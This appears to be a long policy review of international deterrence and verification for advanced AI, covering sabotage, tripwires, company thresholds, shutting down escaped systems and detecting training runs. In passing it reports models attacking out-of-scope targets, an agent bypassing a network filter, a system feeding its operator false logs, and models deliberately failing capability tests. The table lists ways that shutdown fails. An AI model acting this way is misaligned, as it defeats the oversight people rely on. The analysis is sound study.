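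A delay also does not necessarily make the system safer. It does in Tan's model, but only because developers spend the time on safety research. Engineers who had just lost a data centre to a foreign attack would probably spend that time rebuilding, and might skip some tests to catch up.

### Whether the prospect of sabotage deters

Sabotage that works well could still be a poor deterrent. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses roughly as much by halting its AI project as it would in a successful attack. It might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

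Suppose A has to spend 20 to pursue a prize of 100. If B's sabotage would stop the project with probability s, A's expected gain is 100(1 − s) − 20 if it goes ahead and 0 if it gives up, so it will go ahead unless s is above 80 per cent. If sabotage would only delay the project and reduce the prize from 100 to 70, A will go ahead even if sabotage is certain, because it still gains 50.

MIRI acknowledges that real governments may be more cautious than this. A high chance of losing a huge investment might deter risk-averse leaders, even if the expected return looked favourable. But MIRI thinks that fear of domination or pressure at home could push leaders to take risks they would normally refuse.

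Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it refuses all talks and continues despite mild sabotage, it reveals its intentions, and others can prepare. And if rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the state has a reason to use safer ones.

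Their point about safer methods is the most promising, because such methods give A an alternative to giving up. Suppose that A could earn a prize of 60 by keeping people in charge of its research, which B would tolerate, or 100 by starting a recursion, which B would try to stop. Both cost 20, so the cost doesn't affect the choice between them. A then prefers the safer method if sabotage has more than a 40 per cent chance of working, which is half the 80 per cent needed to make A give up altogether.

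This assumes that B can tell the two methods apart. If B might attack the supervised project by mistake, A gains less by choosing it. If false alarms are as common as in the earlier example, A might conclude that B would attack either way and choose the recursion.

### The risk of war

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with this threat is that the target could deter the sabotage. The United States suggested in a 2018 review of its nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering a cyberattack on American data centres would have to take that possibility seriously, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk a nuclear war.

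Suppose that sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of leading to the war described earlier, in which each side loses 2,000. This raises B's expected loss from attacking by 100, from 60 to 160. B would then not attack to prevent a lesser harm, such as a loss of 80, even if it were certain to succeed. It would still attack to prevent its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, which would mean a loss of 1,000, if it saw more than a 16 per cent chance of success.

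However, attacking makes sense for B only if it is confident that A will gain a decisive advantage. If B thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that A's project would make it lose 1,000, and that otherwise the project is harmless, its expected loss from doing nothing is 100. Attacking is then a mistake if B would lose 160 by doing so, even if the attack is certain to work. Because B can see so little of A's project, it may not be confident enough to attack until A has almost finished.

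Rehman and colleagues add that a state which obtains superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to prevent the strike, so each government would feel pressure to attack early, on doubtful evidence. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides study each other's laboratories with near paranoia. AI Frontiers describes how each government might attack because it expected the other to do so, even if neither was close to superintelligence.

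Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will change their ideas of what is acceptable as they come to understand the danger. Most people today regard training a large model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, but mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also note that intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks, so these organisations would need little persuading to prepare to sabotage an AI project.

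Preparing an attack is much easier than ordering one. Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer little support for MAIM, because neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2010 or 2025 had nuclear weapons. If fear of American nuclear retaliation has protected the power grid from cyberattack, which is Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of a successful vague threat, it may also protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM threatens.

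Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, because A might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, since the prospect of losing a project discourages investment in it no matter who the saboteur is. But they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning that A has crossed a line. A will miss that warning if it mistakes the sabotage of a training run for a software fault, and B cannot claim responsibility without inviting the retaliation that secrecy was meant to avoid.

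Cyberattacks seem more likely than missile strikes. Delaney notes that states already use them against one another, while a physical attack on a nuclear power's civilian data centres would be a radical departure. He thinks such an attack would seem less radical if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the AI leader or stealing its models.

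Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months.

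By his own definitions, 25 per cent looks too low for the chance of a delay. The first two steps already include a six-month delay, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. In the remaining 17 per cent, China's attacks do real damage but the United States fights on or keeps racing. These are one person's judgements, but they imply that sabotage on this scale would fail two times in five to make the United States back down.

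### Using the threat to obtain inspections

If B learns too little from espionage, it could demand that A open its projects to inspection and threaten sabotage if A refuses. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as one of the main benefits of MAIM. MIRI objects that the argument is circular, because B needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can get them only if A already believes the threat.

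B could escape the circle by threatening something it can already see, such as a data centre with no known link to dangerous research or a target unrelated to AI. MIRI regards this as close to blackmail and knows of no precedent. A would have strong reasons to resist, and B would have to check any information it got this way very carefully, since A would be tempted to show it a harmless project and hide the real one.

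Hendrycks and Khoja think B can start without inspections. In their account, states begin with the spying and sabotage they can already manage alone. These methods are crude and uncomfortable for both sides, who then prefer to be more open with each other. Verification gradually replaces espionage, while the threat of sabotage remains to enforce whatever they agree. They argue that without such pressure, governments will not hurry to build verification systems.

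This answers the charge of circularity if B needs only a rough picture to make the first threat. A rough picture might be enough, provided that B ties the threat to something large and visible. MIRI recommends moving the red line back from automated research to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of computing power in data centres. B could watch for these from outside and would have much more time to respond.

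However, an early line forbids much harmless activity. A country that could not build large data centres would lose medical research and commercial services along with dangerous projects, and MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A would therefore have more to lose by complying, so B would need a stronger threat. B would also find the threat harder to justify, because it would be proposing to attack a data centre over what might later be done there.

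### Sabotage in tabletop exercises

Since nobody has yet fought over a superintelligence project, some researchers have turned to games. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and several technology companies competing to develop AI that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

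Spying and hacking were widespread in the games, and the theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In "quite a few games", the side in second place launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. In a typical case, China and the Chinese company Tencent discover that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is close to success and mount a joint cyber operation to halt the work or steal it. China was more likely to use force when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. After running the games, the facilitators were considerably more worried that fears about AI could lead to direct military conflict.

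The attacks did not reliably settle the race. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the world less stable. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Players sometimes negotiated at the last minute, but their agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or open fighting before the game ended. Deception was also common. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI further until the safety research is complete, then secretly continues advancing it.

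A first-hand account in a MIRI essay describes a similar pattern in exercises, some of them apparently in the same game. The United States and China sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Even unrestricted sabotage or physical strikes had not yet halted AI development in these exercises, though the essay warns that the sample was small.

These games offer some support for the claim that a losing side would attack, but less for the claim that fear of an attack would stop the leader, because the leader had not been deterred in the games that ended in an attack. Games in which fear of an attack slowed the leader would be harder to spot, since nothing dramatic would have happened.

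The games are limited evidence for several reasons. The findings come from what three facilitators recalled in interviews with an independent specialist, and "quite a few" is not a count. The rules give each team a score for cyber and military power and set out a path to advanced AI, so the designers' assumptions partly determine whether sabotage works. Players who attack on the last turn never face the consequences, as a real government would. The stakes are also lower throughout, because players who start a war over a data centre risk only losing the game.

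### Vulnerable or resilient projects

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because mutual assured destruction removed the gain from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being able and willing to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used the nuclear comparison only to explain the idea, and that MAIM should be judged as preemption, not retaliation. Their reply is fair, but it means that the stability of nuclear deterrence is not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

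Mazarr would instead make AI projects hard to attack, since a frightened government has less reason to launch an attack that would achieve little. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to strike each other's AI, while spreading out, concealing and defending their data centres in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

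This advice depends on Mazarr being right that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment lets one country impose its will on the rest. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into dominance, B would give up its best chance to prevent that dominance by leaving A's data centres alone.

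Once a rival has hardened its data centres, a state may no longer be able to disable them if a system escapes control. The state would then have to rely on the rival to notice the danger and shut the system down.

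## Tripwires and automatic responses

Writers use "tripwire" for two kinds of arrangement. One makes a threat easier to believe by removing the threatening state's option to do nothing. The other only settles in advance when a response is due.

A response tripwire is an arrangement, such as stationing soldiers in an invader's path, that makes a response to a violation automatic or hard to avoid. A capability tripwire is a measured AI ability, such as being able to talk an amateur through making a biological weapon, that is supposed to trigger agreed precautions once reached.

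A capability tripwire can help State B know when to act without giving it a reason to act. In the earlier example, the threat narrowly failed although A thought B was 80 per cent likely to notice the deployment and 80 per cent likely to act if it noticed. With an agreed threshold and a flawless test, B would always notice, and the threat would succeed. But if A thinks B is only 20 per cent likely to act, the chance of punishment is 20 per cent even with flawless testing.

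### Soldiers as a guarantee

During the Cold War the Western powers kept up to 12,000 troops in West Berlin, far too few to defend a city surrounded by East Germany. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what these troops could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would damage America's reputation and anger its public so much that no president could avoid responding. Moscow could foresee this, so the garrison protected the city by committing Washington in advance to respond to an attack.

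In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) dispute both parts of this argument. They doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers force a government to fight. After American troops died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew, and the public did not object. In 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

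They also argue that an attacker may expect a response and still attack if it can win before help arrives, which is called a fait accompli. The attacker may then hold better ground or more resources, which makes the result harder for the defender to reverse.

Reiter and Poast test their argument on three cases in which the defender stationed different numbers of troops. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and Stalin declined. By that autumn North Korea estimated that 500 to 2,400 remained, a presence that American officials called a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be over before the Americans could react.

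In the remaining case, Britain had no troops in Belgium in 1914. German generals assumed that Britain would enter the war but arrive too late to save Belgium or France. Reiter and Poast conclude that a token British force would have changed nothing, while one large enough to slow the German advance might have prevented the war.

The Korean case is the most informative because the United States did intervene in 1950, but the expectation that it would respond too late had already made the invasion attractive. Other things also changed between 1949 and 1950, including the communist victory in China, and Reiter and Poast accept that the troop reduction may not have caused the attack by itself. Their conclusion about Belgium is counterfactual.

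On Berlin, they report that the archives show no Soviet plan to invade the western half of the city, even as a contingency, and conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. But leaders rarely plan attacks they think are hopeless, and the garrison may have helped make this one look hopeless.

In *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward used survey experiments on Americans to look for the public anger on which Schelling's argument depends. Some were vignette experiments, which change one or two details of an imaginary crisis, and others were conjoint experiments, which vary many features at once and estimate how much each one matters. Musgrave and Ward found a tripwire effect that was at best far weaker than analysts and policymakers commonly assume. Their earlier working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), found that attacks on troops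 raised support for escalation only modestly, and that a wish for revenge explained the increase better than concern for reputation did.

Support for intervention was about 3 percentage points higher when tens of thousands of American troops were in the victim's country than when there were none, according to survey results in Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). A few thousand troops had about the same effect, and an alliance treaty raised support by about 5 points.

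Survey respondents have not seen their own soldiers killed, so a real attack might affect them more. There is also some evidence in favour of tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that because of nationalism, even a small force can make it hard for a government to back down. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, found from data since the Second World War that deterrence was stronger when a larger share of American forces was on an ally's territory, and weaker when they were only nearby. Nearby forces can fight too, so this suggests that presence itself sends a signal. But troops already in place also fight sooner, and it is hard to separate the two effects in the data.

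It is hard to imagine an AI equivalent of a tripwire garrison. Foreign engineers living beside A's data centre might notice a deployment, but the deployment would not kill them, so nobody would demand revenge. The fait accompli applies to AI much more easily. In the earlier example, an audience cost of 70 made B retaliate because retaliating cost it only 60. If A's new system helps A defend itself and so doubles that cost to 120, B backs down, even though its commitment looked firm before the deployment.

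### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used voting rules as a tripwire for restoring sanctions. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Restoring sanctions normally takes a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its terms, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

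Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

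The procedure restored the sanctions as its designers intended, but it did not get the Europeans what they wanted. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. Iran later abandoned an agreement it had made in early September on how to resume inspections. By the following spring the United States and Iran were at war.

Snapback was also less automatic than its name implies, because a government still had to start it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and the Europeans waited six years to trigger it. The United States tried in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because it had left the deal two years earlier. A threatened penalty cannot deter A if A already bears it, and by then American sanctions were so severe that the UN's could add relatively little.

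Governments could write a similar default into an AI agreement, so that chip sales to a state stop after a reported violation unless all the parties agree to continue them. B would still lose 60 from the sanctions and would want to lift them, so the default binds B only if B cannot lift them alone. In the Iranian case, any one permanent member could insist on the sanctions, and some traded so little with Iran that they had no economic reason to relent. Very few major economies would have so little to lose from sanctions on the United States or China.

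### If-then commitments

Capability tripwires come from a different tradition, in which AI developers make promises about their own conduct. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains how to choose them. He dates the first major discussion of the idea to late 2023 and notes that most specific proposals had come from AI companies, which explained little about how they had arrived at them.

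The promise is an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain precautions in place, and will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Work can continue until a model has that ability. This makes the promise easier to accept than a general slowdown, because a company that doubts the danger expects never to have to take the precautions or delay its work.

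Karnofsky wants each tripwire to correspond to a plausible route to disaster. He looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. Developers can take easy precautions straight away, so the precautions tied to a tripwire should be difficult enough to need preparation, such as security strong enough to stop outsiders from stealing the model.

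Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes with moderate resources. Two more concern cyberattacks, and another covers a large fall in the cost of professional persuasion. The last is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, which is close to the "intelligence recursion" that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction want to treat as a red line. Karnofsky treats reaching this point as a reason for the developer to take precautions, while they treat it as a reason for a rival to attack.

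A tripwire also needs a test to show whether a model may have crossed it. In 2024 most tests, such as answering questions about pathogens, were far easier than the dangerous task. They could identify models too weak to be dangerous, but a model that passed might still be harmless. Karnofsky therefore suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. If the model succeeded, the developer should assume that it may also have the dangerous ability.

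Because limit evals are expensive, developers would mostly use cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. If a model tries to pass one of these tests and fails, that is evidence that it is safe. That evidence is weaker if the model can tell a test from real use, because it could then fail on purpose.

Karnofsky deliberately leaves enforcement, transparency and accountability for others to work out. A company that crosses a threshold it set for itself must therefore decide whether to keep its promise. Two leading companies faced that decision in 2026.

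### How the companies' thresholds fared

OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical,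 and it began releasing the model two days later.

The released version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The threshold led OpenAI to suspend some work and restrict what most customers could do, but it did not keep the model off the market. OpenAI may well have specified adequate safeguards by then, as its framework required, but the company itself judged whether they were adequate.

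Much depends on those safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

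OpenAI's broader pauses followed misbehaviour rather than a measured ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, it suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, after an agent bypassed a network filter during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Companies may be more willing to stop after an actual failure than after a forecast of what a model could do.

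Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to honour it, in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic still paused some riskier training for several weeks that summer, but outsiders can no longer count on it to stop at a threshold set in advance.

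### Thresholds between states

Anthropic's new condition would work badly between governments. If the United States and China each promised to pause at a threshold only while holding a significant lead, at most one of them would be bound at any time. Neither would have to pause in a close race, when each is most tempted to skip tests. The leader could also resume once its pause had used up the lead. A promise to pause if the other side also pauses avoids this problem, but each side must then be able to verify that the other has paused.

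Both companies stood to gain from deploying, and each chose its own threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided whether its precautions were sufficient. Customers may accept this arrangement, but a rival government would not. Diplomats also could not count on having much time to negotiate a different arrangement, since OpenAI went from its first High launch in cybersecurity to its first Critical model in about seven months.

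OpenAI's response when Astra reached Critical is more encouraging. The company accepted restrictions that burdened it relatively little, such as withholding some abilities from most users. States might likewise keep to a threshold that required them to limit access or notify one another, even if they would ignore one that required them to stop. Such an agreement would still meet one of MIRI's conditions for deterrence, because both sides would know in advance where the line was. It would not settle what B should do if A crossed the line and took no precautions.

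### False alarms

Making the response automatic would settle that question, but it would also remove the chance to correct a mistake. The American military apparently came close to a serious mistake in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when it prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

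The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays further details from CNN. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence together with public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a report, which circulated through the military. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found it was wrong.

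CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and other outlets repeat it without adding independent evidence. CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was carrying. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a Defense Department official told The Daily Beast the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, which neither confirms nor denies the account. The story is therefore credible but unconfirmed. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, since China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest.

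In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) stresses that the AI misled people who were supervising it directly and did not act on its own initiative. He complains that the public debate about rogue AI ignores this danger. Shanahan similarly worries that AI in the intelligence systems surrounding nuclear decisions may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. Deliberate deception could make matters worse. In August 2026, the head of US Special Operations Command warned that simple AI tools were already undermining leaders' trust in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026).

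False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they punish a state that has held back. Suppose that B's automatic system punishes A with probability c if A deploys and with probability f if it does not. Deploying is worth 100 − 150c to A and holding back is worth −150f, so A holds back only if c − f is more than 2/3. A system that catches 90 per cent of unsafe deployments deters A if its false alarm rate is 10 per cent. If the rate is 25 per cent, A will deploy, because holding back reduces its risk of punishment too little to outweigh the gain from deploying.

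A human check can make the system deter A again. If a reviewer cancels nine in ten false alarms and mistakenly cancels one in ten real ones, then c falls from 90 to 81 per cent and f from 25 to 2.5 per cent, and the difference rises to 78.5 percentage points. But the check also lets B avoid retaliating after a real alarm, an option the tripwire was supposed to remove. Since retaliating would add to B's losses, its government would be tempted to find an error where there was none.

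Snapback handled this fairly well by making the penalty slow and reversible. The thirty-day delay gave everyone time to examine the accusation, and the Council could lift the sanctions later. This design suits trade penalties, but it would not suit a response that has to arrive before A's system gives A a decisive advantage.

### When the response cannot be carried out

A government may notice the danger, decide to act and still be unable to. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper dated October 2026, examine what would happen if the United States wanted to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Cutting power is the last of six measures they consider, and each of the others can fail first:

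| Measure | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Voluntary disconnection and cancelled passwords | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
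| Shutting down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Forced network disconnection | Internet and network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system reaches computers abroad |

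The Hugging Face break-in showed how the top row can fail, since OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue. Backup power is also a practical problem, because in two recent events data centres kept running on their own supply after losing their grid connection.

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a moderately dangerous system. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted version. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the courts are the most realistic way to stop the system.

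The finding has limits, since officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a national emergency. Cutting the power probably won't work, even with perfect laws, if a system can copy itself elsewhere faster than anyone can find it and issue an order. The white paper also covers only American authority, and another government might have wider powers over its own data centres. Biddle notes that members of Congress have proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI, but Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

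The difficulty becomes more dangerous when another state has threatened to act unless the system is shut down. If China demanded that the United States switch off an escaped AI system within a day, American officials might agree but still be waiting for a judge to rule when the deadline passed. China would find it hard to distinguish the delay from a refusal.

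## What verification can detect

China would need some way of seeing inside American data centres before it could tell a delay from a refusal. Verification is any method one state uses to check whether another is keeping to an agreement.

An agreement on AI might require a state to find out how many AI chips its rival has and where they are, whether the rival is training a large model, whether it is using a finished model on a large scale, or whether it carried out the safety tests it promised.

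Chips are easier to check than training runs, model use or safety tests. They are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and thousands of them need a large building with a lot of electricity and cooling. A large training run occupies such a building for weeks. Using a finished model also takes chips and power, but an outside observer can't tell from this whether the agreement allows that model. A safety test leaves hardly any trace, because it is a short computation that produces a file. A developer could make up the file or test a different model.

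New research ideas may leave even less evidence for inspectors to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check limits on the research itself. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can do frontier research, so inspectors could monitor both the computing power and the people. That may change as AI does more of the research.

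*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. The verifier has to check that a state's declared work is what the state says it is, and that the state is doing no undeclared work, either in data centres the verifier knows about or in hidden ones.

### A rule on large training runs

Suppose State A and State B agree to declare any training run of more than 10^25 operations. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above this level. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26.

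An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a training run average less than this because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40 per cent of this speed, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, and a run reaches the limit after about 292,000 chip-days.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
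|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

For comparison, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. A cluster of that size would cross the 10^25 limit in about 18 days.

### Finding the buildings

B can use satellites to look for A's data centres without A's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site of this size stands out because it needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but has a row of cooling towers or large water chillers, which is very unusual for such a small building.

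A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The one open study behind the 10-megawatt estimate tested an automated classifier, which found every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of these. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than this classifier.

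Electricity records stop being useful at about the same point. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. At 100 kilowatts, a load looks like those of millions of ordinary business customers. B would also need A's power companies to cooperate.

Satellites can verify some limits on computation better than others. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach it, so B could safely ignore sites that small. If the limit were 10^25, the same site would need less than ten months, and satellites would probably miss it. Satellites could not verify a limit of 10^24, because a single container of chips could exceed it within a year.

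All this assumes that A is not trying to hide its data centres. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think B cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), advises governments to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. This is practical because few companies control the key steps in the supply chain. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site, where inspectors would count the chips and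 install cameras to make sure none left.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. More work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s and in one place, they could cross the 10^25 limit in seven hours. But such a site would be very hard to hide because it would draw about a gigawatt, so the realistic danger is that the missing chips are spread over many smaller sites.

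B could also learn roughly where a chip is without entering the building. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could make another machine reply in its place.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying out location checks in enforcing American export controls. It also suggests checking whether a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its line of business, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. This would test the methods before a treaty depended on them, though China might be reluctant to adopt a system that the United States had built to restrict China's chip imports.

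### Recognising training

Once B knows about a data centre, it has to find out what the chips there are doing. In a large training run, the chips all compute for a moment and then exchange results, waiting for the slowest before they start again. The building's power use rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second. Power use usually doesn't follow such a rhythm when the chips are answering users' requests.

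Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows the rhythm of training's power use even when it drifts. It needs only a meter on the building's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For one data centre, that would mean about three false alarms a day. They combined the evidence from many five-minute periods, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent for a whole run.

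Developers can disguise the rhythm. The best disguise in the study hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the detector caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs within a day. In a small test on a real chip, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing power needed to train an equally good model. At that rate, matching an ordinary run of 10^25 operations would take about 564,000 chip-days instead of 292,000.

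Nobody has tried the detector on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. A detection shows only that some training is going on, which the rule in the example allows. B would have to estimate the size of the run from the power used and the number of days.

Sensors nearer the chips give a more detailed signal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment with a probe that measures the current flowing to a single chip. The researchers made 1,610 recordings, including 680 of attempts to mislead the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues report that a probe of this kind can distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, though some disguises still defeat it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test, also on one chip, that compares the current with earlier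 recordings of permitted work. The test did not include an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector, as a government probably would.

Chips also have built-in instruments that record power, memory use and traffic. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study that used these readings to identify training with 98 per cent accuracy, though accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases of disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) found that training spread over several chips was harder to hide than training on one, because the traffic between the chips also revealed it. This is encouraging, since all large runs use many chips. But the tests used servers with only eight chips, and B would have to trust instruments inside hardware that A controls.

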